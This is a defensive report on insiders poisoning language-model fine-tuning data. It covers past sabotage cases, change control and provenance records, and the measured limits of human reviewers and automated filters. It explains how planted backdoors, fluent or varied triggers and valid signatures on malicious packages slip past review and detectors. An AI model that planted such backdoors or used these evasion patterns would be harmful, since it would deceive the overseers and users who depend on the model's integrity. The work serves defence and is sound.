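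If ByteDance's account is right, the motive matches the 2005 findings, but the intern's position does not, because he was still working there in a junior role on the project he allegedly disrupted. TechNode dates the alleged tampering to June and July, so it may have continued for weeks. Training runs fail for many innocent reasons, which can delay suspicion. The accusation concerns the code that ran the training, not the training examples. It supports the idea that someone inside an AI team might sabotage a model, but it is little evidence of whether anyone would choose to do so through the data.

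### Stealing information is a different act

Some of the best-known insider cases at AI companies involve taking information rather than sabotage. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that in October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device, which officials allege was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. No court has established the allegation, and it does not involve changing a model or its data.

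Band, Cappelli and colleagues (2006) argue in *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* that spies and saboteurs behave largely alike, so espionage cases may also be informative about sabotage. In both groups the researchers found stressful events, worrying behavior and rule violations that employers ignored or missed, and they suggest that the same safeguards might work against both. They also point out that a clean record at hiring offers limited reassurance. The American spy Robert Hanssen, for example, began three years after his background investigation.

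Band and colleagues compared known spies with known saboteurs, so the features the two groups share may be typical of people who get caught, or of employees in general. The researchers recognized part of this problem and called for data on how common the risk factors are. Theft and poisoning also leave different traces. Someone stealing a dataset has to copy it or carry it out, which may stand out from normal work, whereas a labeler can poison it through ordinary edits.

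### Known cases are the ones people noticed

An act of sabotage appears in a collection of cases only if someone notices it, connects it to an insider and reports it or makes it public. Of the 49 cases in the 2005 study, 96% were reported to law enforcement, and 90% of the insiders faced criminal charges. Keeney and colleagues caution that their cases may not represent the ones that never reached the press, a court or the Secret Service. Companies may stay silent because the damage was small, the evidence was weak or they feared bad publicity. Sometimes they don't know who was responsible. In a 2004 survey of 500 security and law-enforcement executives, only 70% could say whether insiders or outsiders were behind an electronic crime or intrusion.

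Known cases of sabotage can overstate how often it crashes systems, because companies may miss more of the quieter attacks. Suppose insiders commit 200 acts of sabotage, of which 100 crash a system and 100 quietly alter data. Companies detect and report 40 of the crashes but only 2 of the alterations. A researcher who collected these 42 known cases would conclude that about 95% of sabotage crashes systems, when the true share is half.

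Relying on detected cases also skews what is known about the saboteurs themselves. When something breaks, managers tend to suspect the employee who has just had a shouting match with his boss. A calm, well-liked saboteur is more likely to escape suspicion and stay out of the statistics. Hindsight adds to this bias, because colleagues interviewed after an arrest may remember oddities they would otherwise have forgotten. The true share of saboteurs with a visible grievance could therefore be well below the share in the known cases, but no sample of undetected saboteurs exists to check this.

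Revenge is prominent in the study partly because Keeney and colleagues left out insiders who mainly wanted money. They would have excluded, for example, an employee at the hypothetical company whom a supplier paid to make the model recommend its products.

### Why quiet data tampering could look different

In the 2005 cases, insiders affected their organization's data in 94% of incidents, most often by changing or deleting it. A few incidents resembled data poisoning. One programmer altered his employer's main product, which carried messages between networks, so that it would insert the letter "i" at random places in the data. He set the change to take effect more than six months after he left. A laid-off application developer changed 4,000 price records to false values. In both cases, the tampering produced plainly wrong output that staff or customers could notice.

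Poisoned fine-tuning data may not cause damage that people notice. If it made a company's model write worse replies to everyone, customers would complain, and the company might discover the sabotage much as victims did in past cases. But few customers would think to report a plausible answer that slightly favored one supplier, and most would never trigger a backdoor.

Poisoning would probably also differ from past sabotage in its timing. A fired administrator with a working password can delete a database months later, but someone who wants to poison a training set must reach it, or the sources that feed it, before training begins. That is easier for current employees, although one who expects to be fired could plant a backdoor before leaving. If the model runs a public chatbot, he could later use the backdoor by typing the trigger as a customer.

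Logs would also be weaker evidence of intent in a poisoning case. When an insider uses a secret account at night to delete files, the method suggests intent, but a labeler's 50 poisoned edits, made under her own name during working hours, would look like the rest of her work.

Motives might also differ. Someone seeking revenge usually wants the employer to feel the damage, so a backdoor that nobody notices would give them little satisfaction. An angry employee might prefer to ruin the model outright or make it insult customers. Lasting, hidden influence is more useful to someone acting for money, for a competitor or for a cause. If so, the employees most likely to attempt the hardest attacks to notice are those who least resemble the saboteurs in the 2005 study. This is an inference from what each kind of attacker stands to gain, and it has not been tested against any collection of cases.

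### What a lack of confirmed poisoning cases would mean

Neither the Ohio conviction nor the ByteDance accusation involved poisoned training examples, and the 49 older incidents took place long before companies fine-tuned language models. These cases are evidence that insiders sabotage computer systems, but only indirect evidence that insiders poison fine-tuning data.

Poisoning could be happening even if a thorough search found no confirmed case. For a case to become public, a company would have to notice its model misbehaving, trace the behavior to particular training examples, show that someone had altered them on purpose, and disclose it. Suppose 100 companies had each suffered one such attack, with a 20% chance of noticing it, a 20% chance of proving it was deliberate if they noticed, and a 20% chance of disclosing it if they had proof. Each attack would then have a 0.8% chance of becoming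 public, and there would be a 45% chance that none of the 100 did.

With 1,000 attacks and the same invented rates, the chance of no public case would fall to about 0.03%. A long absence of cases would be evidence against widespread detectable poisoning, but much weaker evidence against rare or well-hidden attacks. It would also be weaker evidence while the practice is new, because courts are slow. The conviction in Ohio came more than five years after the server crash, even though the sabotage was obvious from the first day and the code contained its author's initials.

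## Controlling and recording changes to training data

Software companies use change control so that no one can alter a product alone. People propose changes instead of editing the official copy directly, someone else approves them, and the system keeps a record. A company can handle its training data the same way. A second person then has a chance to notice a bad edit, and the record makes it hard to alter the data outside the process. The record is the more dependable protection because reviewers miss a lot.

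### A controlled change, step by step

Suppose a support specialist at the hypothetical company wants to add 200 examples about a new refund policy. She writes them in a working copy of the official training set and states where they came from and why the model needs them. The system must list every example her proposal would add, alter or delete, because a reviewer who saw only the new text would miss deletions.

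Software then automatically rejects broken records, looks for duplicates and compares the change with its description. This blocks, for example, a proposal to "fix spelling" that deletes 900 examples. Software can also filter for poisoned content at this point, but in one test from *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most filter settings caught none of 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 benign ones.

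Next, a second person reads the proposal and approves or rejects it. The system should choose this person at random, since a dishonest author would choose a friend or someone in a hurry. If one of 12 reviewers is the author's accomplice, random selection gives the accomplice only about one in twelve proposals, when the author could otherwise send them every one. The approval should apply only to the exact content that the reviewer read. Otherwise the author could get approval for 200 good examples and then replace 50 of them.

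The system merges the approved change into a new numbered version, then freezes that version. The NSA advises storing each updated item as a new entry and documenting the changes, so that the old text remains available for comparison. It also suggests that collectors of public web data freeze edits long enough for reviewers to check them before releasing a snapshot. A company can do the same by closing its dataset to new proposals several days before training, which keeps last-minute edits out of the training run.

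Finally, the training job reads only the approved version of the data. It runs under an account that can read the approved store but cannot write to it, and it checks that the data matches the approved version before it starts. If the check fails, the NSA advises aborting the run and auditing the whole database. Without this step, an engineer could follow every rule about approval and then train on a private copy.

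The same procedure has to cover cleaning scripts, labeling guidelines and the instructions for any model that writes labels. A reviewer may not see a new cleaning rule's effect just by reading it, so she also needs a list of examples before and after the script runs. The original sources, such as support tickets and wiki pages, are harder to control. A company won't require two signatures on every ticket, but it can record which version of a ticket or page each example came from.

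### Who can do what

Least privilege means giving people only the access that their work requires. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. For the hypothetical company, the two principles might produce a division like this:

| Role | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler | Answer assigned tasks | Choose tasks or change other people's answers |
| Data engineer | Propose changes to scripts | Run an unapproved script on the official set |
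| Reviewer | Approve or reject a proposal | Edit the proposal under review |
| Machine-learning engineer | Train on an approved version | Add data or alter the record of the run |
| Storage administrator | Keep the storage running | Sign a dataset version |
| Release engineer | Deploy approved weights | Approve weights |

The 60 people who can alter the training set today would only be able to propose changes to it. A labeler with a grudge could still write false answers, but she could no longer rewrite a colleague's or slip in a batch after the review. The administrator is harder to restrain, since someone who runs a storage system can usually grant himself any permission on it. Under the permissions in the table, he therefore can't sign versions. He could still overwrite the files, but he couldn't pass the new ones off as the approved version.

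A team of three cannot give six roles to six different people. It still gets most of the benefit of separating them if no one approves their own changes and someone who did not write the training data writes the model's tests. In the teaching-chatbot project, the same experts contributed to both the training data and the tests.

Shared accounts defeat these controls. If 20 people know the password of the automated labeling account, the log records that the account changed 3,000 labels but not who changed them. Any of the 20 could also approve their own work by proposing a change under their own name and approving it under the shared account. Each person needs a separate login, and each automated job or AI agent needs its own account with a named owner and credentials that expire. An agent that works for an engineer should not count as the second person for that engineer's changes, because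 the engineer would control both the proposal and the approval.

A company that uses contractors often depends on another firm's records. A labeling agency may replace staff without telling its client, or let several people share one login. The client can ask for a named account for each worker, set to expire when the contract ends. OWASP advises companies to vet data vendors rigorously. The NSA suggests requiring suppliers to certify that their systems are free of known compromised data. However, an agency can honestly sign such a certificate if it doesn't know that one of its labelers is poisoning the set.

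When someone leaves, the company should close their main login and check for open sessions, access keys, passwords to automated accounts and agents running on their behalf. Departing employees used several of these routes in the older sabotage cases. People who change teams need the same check, or the engineer who moved elsewhere remains the 61st person with access. Someone should also reread the leaver's pending proposals to change the training set before merging them. The company should cancel the leaver's signing key for new changes but keep the information needed to check old signatures.

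### What a sample can catch

At one minute per example, one person would need about eight working weeks to read all 20,000 examples, or a day to read a random sample of 500. Each poisoned example has a 2.5% chance of being in the sample. The chance that none of the 50 poisoned examples is in it is about 0.975^50, or 28%, so the sample has about a 72% chance of containing at least one.

But the reviewer also has to recognize a poisoned example when she reads it. If she recognizes one in five, each poisoned example has a 0.5% chance of being both sampled and recognized. The chance of catching at least one of the 50 falls to 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%.

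In general, if a reviewer reads a share s of the set and recognizes a share r of the poisoned examples she reads, and the set contains k of them:

chance of catching at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − s × r)^k

| Examples read | Recognizes all | Recognizes one in five | Recognizes one in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| 2,000 | over 99% | 64% | 22% |
| 5,000 | over 99% | 92% | 47% |

A reviewer's ability to recognize poisoned examples matters as much as the number of examples they read. A reviewer who reads 500 examples and recognizes one in five of the poisoned ones will catch as many, on average, as a reviewer who reads 2,000 and recognizes one in twenty.

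The same arithmetic applies to adding a second reviewer. If both people read the same 500 examples, each recognizes one in five poisoned examples and their mistakes are independent, the chance of catching something is 36%. If they read different samples, it is about 40%. The gap would be wider in practice, because two colleagues with the same training tend to overlook the same things. Separate samples are therefore better for random audits, but every proposal still needs a reader other than its author.

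A suspicious example is valuable mainly as a reason to stop the release and read everything else that its author wrote. A sample of 500 contains 1.25 poisoned examples on average. If the reviewer deletes one and moves on, 49 remain, and the equation that Souly and colleagues fitted still predicts an attack success rate of about 85%. Even if she read the entire set and removed one in five of the poisoned examples, the 40 left would give a predicted rate of 84%.

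### How well people spot planted faults

The "one in five" rate is invented. Measured rates range from nearly 0% to 100%, depending mostly on whether the fault is visible in a single example.

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of how well 48 professional labelers from three companies could spot poisoned images. Each labeler checked one set of 1,000 small images, 10% of them poisoned, and judged whether each image was clean and matched its label. The labelers caught about 92% of the poisoned images that had only a changed label, and about 89% of those with changes to both image and label. They caught less than 14% of those with a subtly altered image and a correct label, hardly better than guessing.

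They also flagged 9% of the clean pictures. If reviewers of customer replies wrongly flagged clean ones at that rate, they would make about 45 false flags in a sample of 500 and correctly flag one or two replies at most. A team that investigates 45 honest mistakes in a day will soon stop treating flags as a sign of sabotage.

Other image experiments have had similar results. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people learned what backdoor triggers typically look like, then tried to pick the one poisoned image out of five, and did no better than chance. People are probably better at spotting poisoned text than such results suggest, because an attacker can change a picture's colors too slightly for anyone to see, whereas any change to a sentence's visible words appears in the text people read. They may still see nothing wrong with those words.

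The evidence on text is limited. *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) asked six doctoral students in machine learning to find anything suspicious in a set of 100 sentences, one of which was poisoned. All six had read the paper describing the attack and had unlimited time, but only two found the sentence. The paper rightly draws no conclusions from so small a pilot, since two out of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

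*SilentRetrieval* (2026) describes a slightly larger exercise, in which three volunteers with Wikipedia editing experience rated 150 planted passages. They thought 78% of the newest kind would probably survive a first review, compared with 34% and 12% of two earlier kinds. The passages were meant to mislead a system that looks up documents, not to train a model, and the volunteers were rating plausibility rather than looking for sabotage. Even so, the differences between the three kinds show that a reviewer's success at catching clumsy poison is a poor guide to how well she will catch careful poison.

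Reviewers can find poisoned examples more easily when the same trigger repeats across them. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), three people searched programming data in which 5% of the examples were poisoned. They found all the poisoned examples with a fixed trigger and 89% of those with a slightly varied one, but only 4% of those with a trigger adapted to each program. One participant said he noticed the same error-handling code three times, then used a text search to find the rest.

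Random sampling removes that advantage. In the hypothetical company's set, a sample of 500 has only about a 13% chance of containing three or more of the 50 poisoned examples, so a reviewer who becomes suspicious at the third one will usually not see enough of them. A reviewer could do better by grouping examples that share an unusual phrase, though this fails if the triggers vary. Reading one author's work in a single sitting could also help, unless the author spread it across several accounts.

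Larger experiments have been done on code review. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them working in software, to review a change of about 140 lines that contained a planted security flaw. Eighty of them got a textbook mistake in a database query, and 65% found it. The other 66 got a less familiar flaw with a similar root cause, in which the program accepted a negative number that it should have rejected. Only 14 of them (21%) found it.

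Braz and colleagues then told the people who had missed the flaw that it was there. Another 20 found it on a second look, but 60 of the 146 never did. Some said they had been looking at style or correctness, not security. Instructions given at the start may help more. In *Less is More* (2022), reviewers told to focus on security were eight times as likely to find a planted vulnerability as those who weren't. A company can apply this cheaply by asking its reviewers of training data to look for sabotage as well as spelling and tone. It can also list concrete signs, such as an odd phrase that recurs or a supplier that is always favored.

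Evidence from real software projects is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 3,000 open-source projects that concluded that code review reduces security bugs. They also cite a finding that only about 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, concerned possible security flaws.

The 21% in the code experiment is close to one in five, but reviewing a program is not much like reading customer replies. A reply with a false refund deadline resembles a wrong label, and a reviewer who knows the policy would probably catch it. A set of facts that are harmless individually but harmful together resembles the subtly altered pictures, and few reviewers would notice anything wrong. None of these experiments had an attacker who knew the reviewers personally. An insider who has worked with them knows what they check, who skims and when, and which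 topics nobody else understands.

### Hashes, chains and trees

A provenance record is a verifiable account of where data or a model came from, who changed it and when. It does not depend on anyone's judgment of the content. Its basic component is the cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a fixed-length number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same number, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with a matching hash. If the company stores the hash of the approved training set, it can later detect a change to any of the 20,000 examples, but the hash does not show who made the change or why.

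A hash chain links a series of records by feeding each hash into the next. A toy version shows the effect. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new record and keeps the last three digits. The records are refund deadlines of 30, 14 and 60 days, and the chain starts from 1. Someone later changes the first deadline to 90:

| Record | Original chain | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| First | 31 × 1 + 30 = 61 → 061 | 31 × 1 + 90 = 121 → 121 |
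| Second | 31 × 61 + 14 = 1,905 → 905 | 31 × 121 + 14 = 3,765 → 765 |
| Third | 31 × 905 + 60 = 28,115 → 115 | 31 × 765 + 60 = 23,775 → 775 |

The second and third deadlines are the same as before, but their hashes have changed. Anyone who kept the original final hash, 115, can tell that somebody altered the history. A forger could fool this toy function by choosing another false record that brings the final hash back to 115, but real hash functions prevent that.

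A Merkle tree arranges hashes so that people can check one example without rereading the whole set. With four examples, A to D, the system hashes each one, then hashes A's result together with B's and C's with D's, and finally hashes those two results into a single root. To prove that C belongs to the version with that root, someone needs only C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. For 20,000 examples, such a proof takes at most 15 hashes. When two versions have different roots, people can find the altered examples by following the branches whose hashes differ.

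### Signatures, logs and the link to the model

Hashes alone do not stop a determined insider, who can alter the data and calculate a new hash to match. A digital signature solves this problem. The signer has a private key, which only she should hold, and a public key, which anyone can use to check her signatures. If an administrator changes the signed dataset, the old signature no longer matches, and he cannot make a new one without her private key. NSA advises signing the original data and having anyone who later revises it sign the revision.

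These signed entries are kept in order in an append-only log, which accepts additions but no edits. Someone who controls the log's storage could still rebuild the whole chain with false entries, so people outside the data team need to keep copies of its latest hash. In one of the older sabotage cases, an insider planted a log entry blaming his supervisor. With individual keys and outside copies, he would have needed the supervisor's key to write a convincing entry, and he could not have changed an old one unnoticed. The NSA says the purpose of such a ledger is to ensure that no single entity can manipulate the data undetected.

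To connect the data to a model, the training system writes and signs a record of each run. The record lists hashes of the dataset, starting model, training code, settings, and resulting weights or adapter. The company has to trust the machine that writes it. Training twice on the same data often gives slightly different weights, so an auditor usually can't confirm the record by repeating the run and comparing hashes.

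The last check happens when the product loads the model. The server calculates the hash of the weights, including any adapter, and starts only if the hash matches the approved one. This detects the swapped model that Banerjee and Aarne worry about. The check works only if the person who deploys the weights cannot also edit the list of approved hashes or turn the check off.

Each step exposes a different kind of tampering:

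| Tampering | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| An administrator overwrites approved examples | The dataset's hash no longer matches |
| He replaces the stored hash as well | The signature does not fit the new hash |
| Someone rewrites an old log entry | The log disagrees with the copy kept outside the team |
| An engineer trains on a private copy of the data | The training record lists an unapproved dataset |
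| A release engineer swaps the adapter | The server finds the wrong hash |
| A labeler writes false answers and a colleague approves them | Nothing in the record |
| Someone edits a wiki page before the company collects it | Nothing in the record |

In the last two rows, every hash matches and every signature is valid because the content was already false when it was first recorded. The signature proves only that the labeler's key signed those exact words, not that the words are true or that she meant well. The log would help investigators only after something else had raised suspicion.

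### Valid provenance on malicious software

In June 2026, a computer worm called Miasma showed that malicious software can carry a valid signature. Microsoft (2026) reported that attackers had published more than 90 malicious versions of 32 software packages under the name of the software company Red Hat on npm, the public registry from which programmers download JavaScript code. Once installed, the packages stole passwords and access keys. Because the attackers had published them through Red Hat's own automated workflow, the packages, in Microsoft's words, "carried authentic provenance signatures."

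Those signatures belonged to build attestations, which are signed statements of where and how a system built a piece of software. Wiz, a cloud-security company, also found the attestations valid. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, traces the first malicious npm packages with valid attestations to an earlier attack, in May 2026. Microsoft says the worm attached forged attestations when it spread to other people's packages, so the point about valid signatures applies to the Red Hat packages but not to everything Miasma infected.

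The attack apparently did not come from a Red Hat employee. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), malware in a code editor extension had compromised an account on GitHub, a service where programmers store and review code. The attackers used the account to insert their code. Red Hat found no product that it had built or shipped with the malicious versions. However, someone reading the attestations could not have distinguished an employee from an attacker using that employee's access.

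Proulx (2026) explains in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* how the attackers got the packages past review. The main branch, the official copy of the code, accepted only reviewed changes, and that protection held. The attackers instead created temporary branches, one of which existed for about a second, and gave each a publishing script with the same filename as the real one. Proulx infers from what npm accepted that it checked the repository and the filename but not the branch. Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* (2026) also quotes Wiz as saying that the malicious changes bypassed code review.

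The attestation for one of these packages correctly listed the temporary branch it came from, but nobody checked that branch against a rule about which branches could publish. A company training a model can make the same mistake if it signs a record of every run but never checks whether the dataset hash in the record is on the approved list.

Stricter rules would probably have stopped this attack. Npm already offered an option that holds a release until a maintainer approves it with a second login step, but projects have to turn it on. The option would have done little against a malicious maintainer, who could have approved his own release. Separation of duties requires someone else to approve it.

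A malicious labeler at the hypothetical company would leave even less evidence to check. Her 50 examples would come from the right account, pass through the right branch, have a colleague's approval and enter the official version. A rule about branches or signatures would not flag them, because only their content would be false.

The attackers deleted their branches and npm removed the malicious versions, but the public log of attestations still preserves the branch names as evidence. Proulx also observed the compromised account taking authenticated actions for about nine and a half hours. He could not tell from outside whether the attackers kept using one stolen credential or switched to others as Red Hat canceled them. In either case, removing the malicious packages did not end the attackers' access. Similarly, deleting a former employee's training examples would not close the accounts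 that person can still use.

### What official guidance asks for

The guide from NSA, CISA and other partner agencies covers the technical record in the most detail. OWASP's shorter, broader entry recommends tracking data origins with a bill of materials (a structured list of a system's components) and using version control to detect manipulation.

| Measure | NSA | OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Track origins and changes | Yes | Yes |
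| Hash and sign datasets | Yes | No |
| Keep an append-only ledger | Yes | No |
| Restrict staff access | In general terms | No |
| Check outside suppliers | Yes | Yes |
| Require a second approver | No | No |
| Report a test of the advice | No | No |

The most surprising omission is approval by a second person, the only measure in the table aimed at someone authorized to make the edit. NSA refers readers to NIST's general catalog of security controls, which does include separation of duties, least privilege and two-person approval. But the catalog covers information systems of every kind, so a company has to decide for itself what counts as a change to training data and who is competent to approve one.

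Some of the advice in NSA's May 2025 guide already looks doubtful. When there are only a few poisoned examples, the guide recommends adding enough clean data to outnumber them so that the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues later showed that dilution helps little against 50 poisoned examples. The guide also suggests that gradual changes in a model's performance usually mean that real-world data has drifted away from the training data, and that abrupt changes suggest an attack. But an insider who adds a few poisoned examples to each new version, or who plants a backdoor that does not affect ordinary performance, would not cause an abrupt change.

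Other parts have stronger evidence behind them. Cryptographers have spent decades attacking hash functions and signature schemes, and a company can rely on the standard ones. But there is little evidence that the complete procedure works when real reviewers face deadlines and an insider who knows the rules. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government organize exercises in which security companies try to poison leading AI models, and that NIST write security frameworks specific to AI. Both proposals concern the largest developers, but the exercises could show whether measures that ordinary companies also use withstand deliberate attack.

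A company can measure how well its own reviewers recognize false examples. A manager outside the data team could plant 50 harmless but recognizable false examples in ordinary proposals, keep a sealed list of them and count how many the reviewers stop. If they stopped 10, their recognition rate would be 20%, with a plausible range of roughly 11% to 33%, and the company could use that figure instead of a guess in the sampling formula. The manager would have to remove the 40 missed examples before training. The test would overstate the reviewers' recognition rate if the planted examples were cruder than what a real insider would write.

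## Screening datasets for poisoned examples

Software can check all 20,000 examples in minutes or hours, while a person would need about eight working weeks. A filter gives each example a score that ought to be higher if someone has poisoned it, then flags every example above a threshold. It cannot flag examples that an insider deleted, because it only scores those still in the dataset.

### What a good filter leaves behind

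Suppose the hypothetical company's filter has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 40 of the 50 poisoned examples and about 200 of the 19,950 clean ones. Precision is therefore 17%, and 10 poisoned examples stay in the set.

Whether 10 are enough depends on the attack. For the backdoor that made Llama comply with harmful requests, the equation from Souly and colleagues gives these predictions for a set of 20,000:

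| Filter's recall | Poisoned examples left | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 86% |
| 40% | 30 | 77% |
| 60% | 20 | 53% |
| 80% | 10 | 10% |
| 90% | 5 | about 1% |

A filter that catches 40% of the poison barely weakens this backdoor. Most of the benefit comes from raising recall above 60%.

Ten examples could still matter in a different attack. In a typical setup from *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning without triggers, the attacker adds about 10 poisoned pairs, or 1% of the set, to make a model include chosen content in its answers on one task. The company's 10 would be only 0.05% of its set, so there would be many more clean examples to counteract them.

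An insider who knows the filter's recall can also plant more poisoned examples. If he plants 250, 50 survive the filter. But the filter would then flag about 400 examples, half of them poisoned, and someone might ask why the number had jumped.

The company also has to decide what to do with flagged examples. Reading 240 of them takes about four hours, and the reader may put poisoned examples back. If the reader recognizes one in five of these and restores everything else that looks fine, 32 of the 40 poisoned examples return to the set. The set then contains 42, and the attack's predicted success rate is about 85%. Deleting everything flagged is safer and removes only 1% of the clean data, although filters tend to flag unusual examples, such as rare complaints, that the model may need. The company can store the deleted examples separately and have someone read them to decide whether to investigate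 their author.

### Text filters and duplicate checks

The filters that take the least compute need only the text. Some compare how often each word appears in the suspect set and in a reference set, then flag examples containing words that are unexpectedly common. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Phantom Transfer* on a standard backdoor whose trigger was the invented word "BadMagick". The filter caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. It caught none of the examples in another poisoned set, which was built around Israeli dishes and used only ordinary words.

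Duplicate filters find exact copies by comparing hashes and near copies by counting shared runs of words. They would probably catch an insider who pastes the same false answer 50 times, but they might miss one who has a language model reword it each time. A strict filter could also delete hundreds of good customer support replies, because agents reuse approved wording.

Perplexity filters use a language model to measure how predictable a text is. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A random string in the middle of a sentence raises the perplexity, so these filters work against crude triggers. However, fluent poison can be more predictable than clean text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that poisoned inputs had a lower median perplexity than clean ones on all three tasks, so a filter that flagged high perplexity found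 few of them.

Companies may already run quality filters for other reasons, but these filters offer little protection against fluent poisoned text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compares how often poisoned and clean texts pass the filters that developers use to prepare training data. For three published attacks, pass rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the poisoned text passed more often. One widely used quality classifier passed 42.6% of text from Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately corrupting text, but only 11.2% of real English web pages.

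Quality classifiers can catch some poisoned examples. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes an attack on pretraining in which a classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to disguise the texts. An employee writing fake support replies has real ones to imitate and probably writes well, so a quality classifier may miss them.

### Review by a language model

A language model can assess both the meaning of an example and its wording. The company gives it the prompt, the answer and a list of things to look for, and it returns a score or a verdict. Fatigue does not affect the model as it did the human reviewers in the previous section's experiments, who tired after the first few hundred examples.

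Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini review samples in two ways. In the basic version, the model read 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes and removed examples that matched them. This caught all the "BadMagick" examples. In the other version, the researchers told the model exactly how the attack worked. It caught every example in the set of Israeli dishes and in the set of harmless biographical details that led a model to adopt Hitler's persona, with almost no false positives, but this depended on knowing what the details meant together.

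A real company would not have a description of the attack. The basic version flagged 7.8% of examples in clean data. At that rate, the hypothetical company would lose about 1,560 clean examples even if nobody had poisoned the dataset.

Poisoned examples that resemble legitimate data can also go undetected. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tests an attack meant to make a model reveal other contributors' questions. In each poisoned example, the prompt requests a question on some topic and the response is a sensible question. A language model judged each example on relevance, safety, confidentiality and other criteria. It caught 4% of the poisoned examples, and fewer than 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. No single example had anything wrong with it, so the attack did not need to evade this judge.

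### Outliers in a model's representations

Each layer of a model turns an input, such as a text or picture, into a list of numbers called a representation. Inputs that the model treats alike usually have similar representations. If poisoned examples teach the model to respond to a trigger, their representations may form a small separate group, even when the examples look ordinary to people.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this idea into a filter for image classifiers:

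1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with the same label and record each one's representation from a late layer.
3. Average these representations and subtract the average from each one, so that the group is centered on zero.
4. Find the direction in which the centered representations vary most.
5. Project each centered representation onto that direction and square the result. This is the example's score.
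6. Remove the highest scores, repeat for the other labels and train a new model on what is left.

In symbols, if R(x) is an example's representation, m is the average and v is the direction of greatest variation, written as a vector of length 1:

score(x) = ((R(x) − m) · v)²

For example, in a dataset of five examples with two numbers each, four clean examples are at (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a poisoned one is at (10, 0). The average is (2, 0), so the centered points are (−2, 1), (−2, −1), (−1, 0), (−3, 0) and (8, 0). These vary most in the first number, and squaring it gives scores of 4, 4, 1, 9 and 64. The poisoned example has by far the highest score.

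The user has to guess how many examples are poisoned. Tran and colleagues removed 1.5 times the assumed number to leave a margin for error. A company that correctly guessed that 50 examples were poisoned would remove 75, at least 25 of them clean.

The researchers tested the method on sets of small photographs with 5,000 images per label, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. In most runs, few or no poisoned images remained after one round of removal, and the retrained model misclassified triggered images about as rarely as a model trained on clean data. In the worst run, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one label, which made that label's clean images more varied.

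The method's mathematics shows why rare poison is harder to find. Let ε be the poisoned share of a group, and let σ² be an upper limit on how much the clean or the poisoned examples vary in any direction. Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the two kinds if their averages are far enough apart:

squared distance between the averages ≥ 6σ² / ε

To meet this condition, the averages must be about 11σ apart at a poisoned share of 5%, and about 49σ apart at the hypothetical company's 0.25%. The method might still work at shorter distances, but the proof does not guarantee it.

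Attackers soon produced poison without this separation. The poisoned images in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) had no visible trigger. The researchers told the filter which category to search. Of the 800 images there, 100 were poisoned, and the filter was allowed to remove 135. It found none of the poisoned images for most of the category pairs tested, and about half at best.

Language models that write text raise another difficulty, because examples such as replies to customers have no labels to group them by. One workaround is to treat the whole dataset as one group. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 28 versions of the filter against nine attacks on models that write short descriptions of code. The versions differed in how many directions of variation they used, which model supplied the representations and how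 much data they removed.

The filter's usual settings often failed where other settings worked. Against one attack that poisoned 5% of the data, the usual settings left the attack success rate at 100%, while the best settings cut it to 4%. When 1% of the data was poisoned, filters that used 10 or more directions of variation in the data left an average success rate of 11%, compared with 98% for those that used one to three. This is consistent with the mathematics, since a few poisoned examples may not account for the greatest variation in the dataset. At higher poisoning rates, using fewer directions worked slightly better.

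A company could not have picked the best version in advance, because Le and colleagues identified it by retraining a model after each filter and testing it with the real trigger. Every version removed 10% or 15% of the data, which would be 2,000 to 3,000 of the hypothetical company's examples. The researchers then tested a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1% of the data poisoned and filter settings chosen for the attack. The attack's success rate fell from 25% to 12.5% for one kind of trigger and from 100% to 50% for another, but stayed at 100% for the simplest kind, a fixed piece of code.

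Le and colleagues also found that a filter's recall was only weakly correlated with how well the attack worked afterward, with a rank correlation of 0.31 (1 would be perfect agreement). The share of kept examples that were clean was more strongly correlated, at 0.76. Recall alone is therefore an incomplete measure of how well a filter protects against poisoning.

A different outlier detector gave the best result in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*. It learns what normal text looks like and flags whatever differs most. It caught 39% of the poisoned examples, with a precision of 37%, when applied only to the answers, but none when applied only to the prompts. If that recall held for the hypothetical company's backdoor, about 31 poisoned examples would remain, enough for a predicted success rate of 78%.

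### Training loss and gradients

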